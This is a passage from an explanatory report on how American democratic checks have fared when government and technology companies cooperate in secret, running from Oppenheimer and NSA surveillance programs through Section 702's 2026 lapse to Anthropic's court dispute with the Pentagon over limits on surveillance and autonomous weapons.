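A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. But the commission's counsel could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against him. It cleared him of the specific charges about the hydrogen bomb but criticized his lack of enthusiasm for it. Time's *A Matter of Character*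 reported that the majority also worried that he had exercised "highly persuasive influence" on questions that weren't purely technical.

The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract would have expired. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb, and his admission that he had lied to security officers in 1943 gave it some support. The physicist Henry Smyth dissented (*Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, 1954). In 2022 the energy secretary threw out the decision, calling the process flawed and in breach of the commission's own rules (Department of Energy, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, 2022). The order found that the case seemed to have had more to do with discrediting Oppenheimer in debates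 over weapons policy than with anything else, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance*.

Oppenheimer kept his job running a research institute in Princeton and could say what he liked in public. But he lost access to the secrets that were central to the policy debates, and the government could take that access away without proving a crime. The council of the American Physical Society, with Bethe as president, warned in a statement printed in the American Institute of Physics' magazine that advisers who fear for their clearances may give advice that is politically safe instead of technically sound. An AI safety researcher who needs a clearance to take part in the government's classified tests would face the same pressure. The researcher might report a dangerous result honestly, but would have reason to hesitate before arguing against a deployment that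 senior officials wanted.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was futile. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department offered to help rewrite it, the magazine refused, and the government sued to block publication. It argued that even public facts could become dangerous enough to suppress when combined.

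In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the technical passages. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized nation build one sooner. He reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would badly damage press freedom, but a later court or legislature could repair that, whereas the result of wrongly letting it publish might be nuclear war. He decided the case on this "disparity of risk." He had considered appointing independent experts but concluded that they would only add more opinions. Bethe, whose own article the government had once cut, gave a statement supporting the government.

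The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how other newspapers published the secret, the government gave up its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

That reasoning could justify secrecy about almost any technology that credible people call catastrophic, and the heads of the leading AI companies have compared their own technology to nuclear war. Secrecy may be justified in some cases, such as instructions for making a pathogen. The press won in 1979 because outsiders could work out the secret from physics. A reporter can't work out from first principles how the Pentagon is using a model, so there may be no second newspaper able to publish the same story.

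### The telegraph companies

During the war, government censors read international telegrams. In August 1945, as censorship was ending, Army officers asked the three main companies that carried these telegrams to keep handing them over. ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed, provided the attorney general didn't rule the arrangement illegal. The officers went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that refused. ITT gave in, and RCA also joined. The arrangement became Project SHAMROCK, which the NSA took over after the agency's creation in 1952.

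The companies took no payment and knew they might be breaking the law. They asked for protection, and in 1947 the secretary of defense assured them that the Truman administration would not prosecute them. The program ran without warrants. It began as a way to read foreign governments' messages, but the NSA later searched the telegrams for the names of American citizens too, including opponents of the Vietnam War. By the early 1970s its analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month to read.

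SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, as investigators were closing in. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh had revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was spying on Americans at home, and the Senate had set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. Church made SHAMROCK public in November 1975 over the Ford administration's objections. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to get a warrant from a special secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

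The press and Congress corrected the abuse, but only after thirty years and with help from the Watergate scandal, which had left the presidency unusually weak. Nobody went to prison, and after 2001 the government again got telephone companies to help it get around the warrant rules. ITT's reversal is probably the most useful detail for AI. The company had a sound legal objection, but it held out for only a few days, until a competitor agreed. Anthropic held out longer against the Pentagon in 2026, but its competitors also signed agreements.

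### Why no garrison state arose

Lasswell's main prediction failed. Americans kept voting presidents out of office, and Congress never became merely ceremonial. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, offers an explanation. Friedberg looks at how the government got money, soldiers, weapons, military research and the industries behind them between 1945 and about 1961. In each case, influential people proposed a more powerful central state and lost. According to the Claremont Review of Books, their plans would have meant higher taxes, central planning and government weapons factories.

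The numbers support him. Defense spending stayed below 10 percent of national output for most of the 1950s and 1960s, and the share of eligible young men drafted fell from 6 percent in 1953 to under half a percent by 1960, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fortress America*. The government also bought a larger share of its weapons from private companies than ever before.

Friedberg gives most of the credit to institutions and ideas. The separation of powers gave opponents several places to block a plan. In 1952, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Distrust of government strengthened the groups that would have had to pay, and Friedberg thinks it also restrained the presidents, many of whom sincerely believed the state should stay small.

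Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, had suggested a simpler explanation: nuclear weapons are so destructive that even a weak government can have a formidable military. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and built a very different state, which is a good argument against the view that the technology determined the outcome. But nuclear weapons may still have made restraint easier, since a country that relies on them needs fewer soldiers. The historian Michael Hogan accepts that things could have been much worse, but points to the military's influence in civilian affairs and an "increasingly imperial presidency".

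Friedberg focuses mainly on what the government took from society and says he is not primarily concerned with effects on law or culture. The resistance he describes begins when the government asks people for taxes or military service, but it could run secret programs without asking most people for anything. Neither SHAMROCK nor the hearing that removed Oppenheimer needed a new tax, so both could happen in a country that was successfully resisting a garrison state.

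### Which restraints would apply to AI?

Resistance to taxes would probably be a weak check. Cold War presidents had to ask Congress for the money to build bombers, but private investors pay for most AI data centers, and the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers are too small to start a tax revolt. The draft also matters less, because AI tools need few operators. Lasswell foresaw that unskilled workers would get less consideration as factories and armies needed them less, and AI could extend that to many more people. A huge government-funded AGI project would revive the argument over taxes, unless its sponsors hid the funding as Stimson did.

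Private contractors would still matter, but less than Friedberg's argument suggests. Cold War contractors kept the government from building a large weapons industry of its own, yet private ownership did not make the telegraph companies protect their customers. The Washington Examiner's review of Friedberg questions how private an arms maker is when it depends on federal research contracts and employs former officers as salesmen. AI developers depend less on the government for now because they have many other customers.

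Anti-statist ideas are still strong in Washington, but in AI policy they mostly work against regulation. An official who dislikes regulation can abolish public safety tests and still let an intelligence agency use the same models in secret. Eisenhower's distrust of big government extended to the military's budget, and we will need politicians who also distrust military and intelligence uses of AI.

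The separation of powers should carry over best, because it doesn't depend on what a weapon costs or how many people operate it. Congress can still cut off money and summon witnesses, and a court can still stop a seizure, but they first need to know what is going on. Engel, for example, had all the formal powers of a congressman who controlled the Army's budget, but Patterson planned to show him only what the roads cost.

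## What did the surveillance partnerships after 9/11 do to democratic checks?

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA bypass the secret surveillance court that Congress had created through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after SHAMROCK. The companies that carried most of the country's international calls cooperated. Leaks, lawsuits and declassified documents have since revealed much about the arrangement, and it is probably the best modern evidence of how American checks function when the government and technology companies work together in secret.

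### The October 2001 authorization

Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA, told the White House soon after the attacks that the agency could do nothing more under existing law. According to a draft internal history by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which leaked in 2013, his staff objected that an ordinary court order took four to six weeks to produce any data, and that even the emergency procedure took a day or more. They also objected that the NSA needed an order to get a foreigner's email from an American webmail company, a problem nobody had foreseen when the law was passed in 1978. Congress could have fixed this, and on September 20 the agency's general counsel asked the White House about one proposal, but the inspector general found no record of an answer. Some officials apparently feared that a public debate would reveal the NSA's methods.

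Instead, the vice president's lawyer, David Addington, drafted a presidential authorization, and Bush signed it on October 4. It let the NSA collect calls and emails without a court order when there was probable cause to believe one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. It also let the agency collect *metadata*, the records of who contacted whom and when, on much looser terms. Bush renewed it about every 45 days until the last authorization expired in February 2007.

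President Bush authorized the warrantless surveillance program before the Justice Department had written any opinion on whether it was legal, according to the five-agency *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009), as quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009). The Justice Department's inspector general found that the department had relied on a single lawyer, John Yoo, whose analysis was factually flawed.

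Secrecy also kept out the people whose job was to check the program from inside. The NSA's own inspector general did not get clearance until August 2002. He discovered that some NSA staff had broken the terms of the authorization without knowing it, because Addington had refused to let them read it. Nobody had reported certain violations to the proper overseers, because none of them had the clearance to see the report. Until 2006, the only surveillance court judges who knew about the program were two successive chief judges. Officials let one of them, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, read a short legal memorandum about it but not keep a copy.

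An internal check did work in March 2004. More Justice Department lawyers had gained access to the program, and they concluded that FISA prohibited the NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata. The White House counsel signed the next renewal in place of the attorney general. Several senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI nearly resigned, and Bush gave up that part of the program eight days after the renewal. But in July the surveillance court issued an order that restored essentially the same power, with limits on which data links the NSA could use and how many people could see the results.

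### Willing, paid, compelled and unwitting companies

Two companies contacted the NSA to ask how they could help before President Bush had authorized any of the surveillance. After he authorized it, NSA staff visited three telephone companies and told them that participation was voluntary. Each agreed within days. Together the three gave the agency access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. The NSA's internal history identifies the companies only by letters. In 2015 the New York Times and ProPublica matched other leaked documents to AT&T, which one document praised for its "extreme willingness to help".

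AT&T helped with the surveillance at a building in San Francisco, where technician Mark Klein looked after the room that connected the company's fiber-optic network to the rest of the internet. The cables met on the seventh floor, but Klein found that they also ran to Room 641A on the sixth, which only workers with NSA clearances could enter, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’*. His documents described splitters that copied the light in the cables and sent the duplicate to the secret room without interrupting customers' traffic. Klein gave the documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that was suing AT&T. Parts of them became public in May 2006, according to EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* (2006).

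Two of the companies also sent the NSA their long-distance and international call records in bulk, hourly or daily. The records contained no audio, but analysts could start from a suspect's number and trace its contacts, then those contacts' contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, three steps from one suspect would take in more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

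The NSA paid for some of this access. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the agency had budgeted $278 million that year to pay companies for access to communications networks, down from $394 million in 2011. Payment doesn't prove that a company cooperated willingly, because the government also reimburses firms for the cost of obeying orders.

Some of the voluntary help became compulsory because the companies wanted it to be. In 2003 one of the three telephone companies, worried about its liability, asked the attorney general for a written opinion and an order to comply, and got a letter containing both. After the program became public in December 2005, another provider said it would rather hand over call records under a court order. The surveillance court signed one on May 24, 2006, and the records kept arriving without a day's break. The order made the company much safer from lawsuits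 and gave its customers tighter limits on who at the NSA could see their records, along with more supervision by the Justice Department.

Internet companies mostly took part because they were legally compelled to. Under PRISM, a program that began in 2007, the government gives a company an identifier, such as a foreign target's email address, and the company must turn over the messages sent to or from it. Microsoft joined first, followed by Google, Facebook and Apple. Since 2008 the legal basis has been Section 702 of FISA. The surveillance court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government picks its targets without a judge's approval for each one. The targets must be foreigners abroad, but the NSA also gets the messages Americans send them.

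In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to link their data centers overseas. Both companies were already obeying the NSA's legal demands, but they did not know about the copying and so had no chance to object.

### Companies that refused

The NSA's internal history describes a few companies that did not take part. One internet company asked the attorney general to certify that the program was legal. Its chief executive reportedly agreed to help, but the company stayed out for fear of lawsuits. At another company, the general counsel wanted advice from an outside law firm, but the NSA decided that telling one more lawyer was too risky and dropped the company. This left the NSA with partners who were more willing to take the government's word that the program was legal.

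Accounts of the telephone company Qwest conflict. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused to hand over call records because the NSA would not go to the surveillance court first. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, said in papers filed in his own insider-trading case that the NSA had approached the company in February 2001, before the attacks, and had cut it out of a valuable contract after he refused. A jury convicted Nacchio in 2007 without hearing that evidence, so nobody has properly tested the claim. The internal history describes a "Company E" that the blog emptywheel (2013) presumes was Qwest, while noting discrepancies between the accounts. In that history, the NSA asked for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics. The chief executive, who would be Nacchio if Company E was Qwest, agreed, but the general counsel later said no.

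Yahoo's refusal is much better documented. The company received its first demands in 2007 and argued that obeying them would violate its users' constitutional rights. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed, and the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. It began handing over data in May and lost its appeal in August.

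All of this happened in secret. The appeals court published a censored version of its ruling in January 2009 but removed Yahoo's name, and the public learned about the threatened fine only in September 2014. Yahoo could not tell its users that it had fought for them, so it gained no customers by fighting. Other companies could not easily join the case or learn from it. A developer that resists a secret demand for its AI model could also have to fight without public support.

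### From exposure to reform

In April 2004, President Bush told an audience in Buffalo that wiretaps still required a court order. Before that year's election, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times had drafted a story on warrantless wiretapping. Officials told the paper that publishing it would endanger the country, and its editors held it for more than a year. Voters re-elected Bush without knowing that what he said in Buffalo was untrue. The Times published the story on December 16, 2005.

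EFF sued AT&T the following month in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, but in July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker let the case proceed, partly because officials had already confirmed so much about the surveillance. For a while, it seemed the courts would decide whether the companies had broken the law.

The surveillance court was also getting stricter. In January 2007 it took over supervision of the wiretapping, and that May it began to require its own approval for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The NSA went from monitoring 11,000 foreign phone numbers and email addresses under the program to monitoring 3,000. The administration told Congress that this had opened an intelligence gap. Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and replaced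 it in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702. Exposure of Bush's program had led Congress to legalize the surveillance and expand it. The inspectors general found that the new law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than the part of the program Bush had acknowledged.

The act also ended *Hepting*. It required courts to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful. The NSA had sent its partners 147 such letters. The March 2004 letter qualified even though only the White House counsel had vouched for the program's legality that month. Barack Obama, who had promised to filibuster immunity, voted for the bill. Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009, an appeals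 court upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear them in 2012.

A fair argument for immunity is that after a terrible attack, a company has little choice but to trust the attorney general, and bankrupting it for doing so would be unjust. But the lawsuits were also one of the few ways to find out what had happened, and Congress replaced them with nothing as effective. An AI developer that gets a secret request and a reassuring letter today could reasonably expect the same protection.

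The surveillance was also hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a group of lawyers, journalists and human-rights workers challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners the NSA was likely to target. Some had spent money traveling to meet sources in person to avoid being monitored. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four for lack of standing. The majority held that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the NSA would collect their messages, and that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a risk that was not "certainly impending". The government had told the justices that criminal defendants could challenge the law instead, because prosecutors would notify them when evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. But prosecutors had never given anyone such a notice, and did not start until October 2013.

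About three months after the ruling, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave reporters thousands of secret documents. On June 5, 2013 the Guardian published a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was one of those customers, so it could prove that it had been surveilled, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not. On May 7, 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU. The law let the government collect business records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges held that this could not mean everybody's records. The government also argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing the law, but the judges said Congress could hardly have endorsed a reading that few people had known about. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk program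 that November and left the records with the phone companies.

Progress was different in each program:

| Program | Began | Became public | Congress acted | Start to exposure | Exposure to legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | July 2008: authorized a broader version | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Bulk phone records | November 2001 | May 2006 in the press; June 2013 with documents | June 2015: ended bulk collection | 4 years 6 months, or 11 years 7 months | 9 years, or 2 years |
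| PRISM | September 2007 | June 2013 | January 2018: limited some searches of the data | 5 years 9 months | 4 years 7 months |

This is faster than SHAMROCK, which stayed hidden for thirty years. The phone-records case also shows how much the checks depend on the quality of the evidence. USA Today described the call-record database in May 2006, but the companies disputed parts of the story, officials would not confirm it, and the program ran for nine more years. It ended about two years after the court order itself became public. An insider had to commit a serious crime to release that order, and without it the checks that later worked would probably have remained blocked.

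Documents are not always enough, either. EFF also sued the NSA, in *Jewel v. NSA* (2008), over the copying of internet traffic. A judge held in 2015 that Klein could not show what the government did inside Room 641A, because he had no first-hand knowledge of it. The case ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the copying was constitutional.

### Did people read and search less?

Surveillance can weaken democracy even if nobody misuses the data, by making people afraid to read about certain subjects. This *chilling effect* is hard to measure, because people don't leave records of what they decided not to look up. Two studies used the publicity about government surveillance in June 2013 as a natural experiment.

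The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", over 32 months. He fitted separate trends to the months before and after June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20 percent, and traffic that had been rising began to decline. Less sensitive articles did not show the same break.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's index of search volume for 282 terms in eleven countries. They first had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government. After the revelations, searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by about two percentage points on the index relative to the others. The effect also appeared outside the United States.

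The second design is stronger because it compares many terms in many countries at the same time. Other events may explain part of Penney's larger figure. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism that would have faded anyway. Both studies also measure the effect of learning about surveillance. Readers can't fear a program they haven't heard of, so the chilling effect came partly from the same disclosures that made reform possible.

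### Encryption and the Apple case

The companies reacted most strongly to the tapping of their private cables. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centers, and in 2014 Apple began selling phones whose contents it could not unlock. In 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Companies also asked the surveillance court for the right to publish how many secret demands they received. In January 2014 the government agreed to let them report the numbers in broad ranges, such as 0 to 999.

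Encryption limits what data a company can hand over, whatever its managers think of the government. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Apple can still hand over photos and backups when it holds the keys. AI developers would find Signal's approach harder to copy, because a model normally has to process a user's words in readable form on the company's computers.

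In February 2016 the FBI persuaded a magistrate judge to order Apple to write software that would undo some of an iPhone's protections and help agents guess its passcode. The phone had been used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it wanted access to only one dead terrorist's phone. Apple replied that the government could then demand the same software for any phone, and that forcing engineers to write code violated the company's freedom of speech. The day before the hearing, the government said somebody else had offered a way in, and it soon dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not tried all its options before going to court.

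Apple had a great advantage over Yahoo because its dispute took place in an ordinary court, where anyone could read the order. Other technology companies filed briefs in its support, and politicians had to take sides. But the case ended without a precedent, so the next company that gets a similar order will have to argue the question again.

### Were the programs lawful and useful?

The government had a serious legal case for collecting call records in bulk. The Supreme Court had held in 1979 that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the phone numbers they dial, and at least fifteen judges of the surveillance court approved the collection. Officials also argued that the NSA had to collect the records before it could know which ones mattered.

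The evidence that the phone records were useful is weak. In 2013 the NSA's director said that its surveillance programs had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities, but that figure combined the phone records with Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the phone records separately. In January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the phone records program had no adequate legal basis. The majority could not find one case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. The inspectors general had earlier found only slightly more value in Bush's program as a whole. Hayden told them it was extremely valuable, and many FBI agents considered its leads worth following, but most leads had no connection to terrorism. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that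 the program generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA had kept too few records for anyone to judge how useful the program was to its own work.

Section 702 has a much better record. In July 2014 the same oversight board found the core of the program lawful and valuable. The board's examples included the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email. The government now says the program contributes to most of the president's daily intelligence briefings. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) calls Section 702 one of the country's most critical surveillance authorities.

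The main complaint is that after the NSA has collected Americans' messages, the FBI can search part of the database for an American's name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that agents had looked up 133 people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020 and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the intelligence agencies' fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. That is a real correction, but the FBI still approves its own searches. In September 2023 the oversight board split three to two in favor of requiring court approval for these searches, and a federal judge in Brooklyn held in a ruling released in January 2025 that warrantless searches had violated the Constitution. That same month President Trump removed the board's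 three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

### Section 702 after its expiry

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. The law had covered telephone companies, email services, cloud storage and similar businesses. It now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to send or store communications, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Congress was responding to secret court rulings that a certain kind of company, reportedly a data-center operator, did not have to comply. Supporters said they meant to close only that gap, but the new definition could cover many businesses that have a server in the building. EPIC, a privacy group, wants Congress to revise the wording (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House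 Votes Against Extension*). The law probably covers AI developers that store users' conversations in large data centers, although no published ruling confirms this.

The 2024 law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress extended the program to April 30 instead. The House then passed a three-year version by 235 votes to 191 (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026), but the Senate rejected it. Both chambers then passed another extension, of 45 days. In exchange, Senator Ron Wyden got a promise that the government would declassify a secret court opinion on the program within 15 days (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026), but the opinion was still secret in December.

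In June Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and political loyalist, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Democrats who had supported the program withdrew their votes. McDaniel (2026) reported that even the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, had worried publicly about a "weaponized" intelligence director. The last attempts to extend Section 702 failed, and it lapsed on June 12.

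The surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved new yearlong procedures on March 17, 2026, and the law lets these run to the end of their term. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey government demands and keep their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) cites as the precedent the court's 2008 ruling that Yahoo had to obey a demand even though the law behind it had expired. A company that refused today would face a fine of at least $250,000 a day. In 2025 the program had 349,823 targets, about four times as many as in 2013.

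Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new members arrive. Some supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil-society groups have objected that this would avoid a proper debate on a warrant requirement. Wyden says he has never felt so close to real reform. Congress had not settled the question by December 4.

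If Congress does nothing, the government will lose this power on March 17, 2027 and will generally have to seek a court order for each target. But two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have suggested another way around the deadline. In a June 6 letter, they urged the administration to look for gaps in its intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill them.

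## What happened when an AI developer refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026?

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and both sides then had to explain themselves to judges in filings that anyone can read. Yahoo, by contrast, had to fight the government in a secret court. Two federal courts have ruled on the Anthropic dispute, and they disagree about why the government acted.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

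American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Claude's developer, Anthropic, got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the Pentagon raised no concern about the company as a supplier before the dispute.

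Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target, decides to attack it and launches the weapon by itself. Anthropic, however, couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

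In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a term allowing any lawful use. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the term be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

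Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. Better models could eventually remove that objection. His objection to surveillance was partly that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing statutes weren't written to address, some of which might be lawful only because Congress had never considered them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the two limits.

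The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 and an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Press reports named the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael still took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might one day disable its software.

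### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats make more sense as pressure on Anthropic than as a judgment about risk, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

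Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude for its payroll.

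Agencies began complying that same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

On March 3 Hegseth formalized the designation under a 2010 law on sensitive military computer systems (Section 3252 of Title 10) and a 2018 law on technology purchases across the federal government (Section 4713 of Title 41). The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

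Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to use two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company filed its other claims in a district court in San Francisco.

### What the other developers signed

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had recently accepted the any-lawful-use term for classified work.

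OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's ban. It published part of the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud and keep control of its own safety filters. Many people, including some of its employees, criticized the deal. Within days, the company announced new wording, which said that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement.

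Google followed in April, agreeing to let the government use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose, according to The Information, a technology news site. The contract reportedly said the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked. Amodei is a competitor, and the contracts are closer to Anthropic's terms than that phrase suggests, because OpenAI and Google both got wording on the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's public stand may even have helped them get it. The contracts differ from Anthropic's terms mainly in who can change the limits. Anthropic's prohibitions would have held even if the Pentagon's lawyers found a use to be legal,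 while limits based on current law and policy can change when officials revise the policy. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for collecting Americans' messages incidentally, as happens under Section 702.

### The argument against a company veto

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected instead to a company having the final say.

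Voters can remove the officials who set military policy, but not the managers of a company whose restrictions get soldiers killed. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that authority over the military belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's lawyers to answer. The terms "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" lack sharp boundaries, so a supplier that interprets them helps decide the hardest cases. The objection to a company veto also applies to conditions that Anthropic's supporters would hate. For example, a company with factories in China might forbid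 the use of its model to defend Taiwan.

Much of this is right. Amodei agreed publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If an army needed a company's permission to fight, the country's voters would have lost control of something important. But the Pentagon could have avoided that by buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Refusing to sell a product for a certain use becomes a veto only if the customer has no other supplier, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

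The appeal to elected government is also weaker than it sounds, because the any-lawful-use policy came from Hegseth's memorandum and Congress had not voted on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Congress wrote specific rules for both, companies would have less reason to write their own, and the Pentagon would have a much better claim to be carrying out the voters' wishes.

### The California ruling

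Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's regulations instead required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief.

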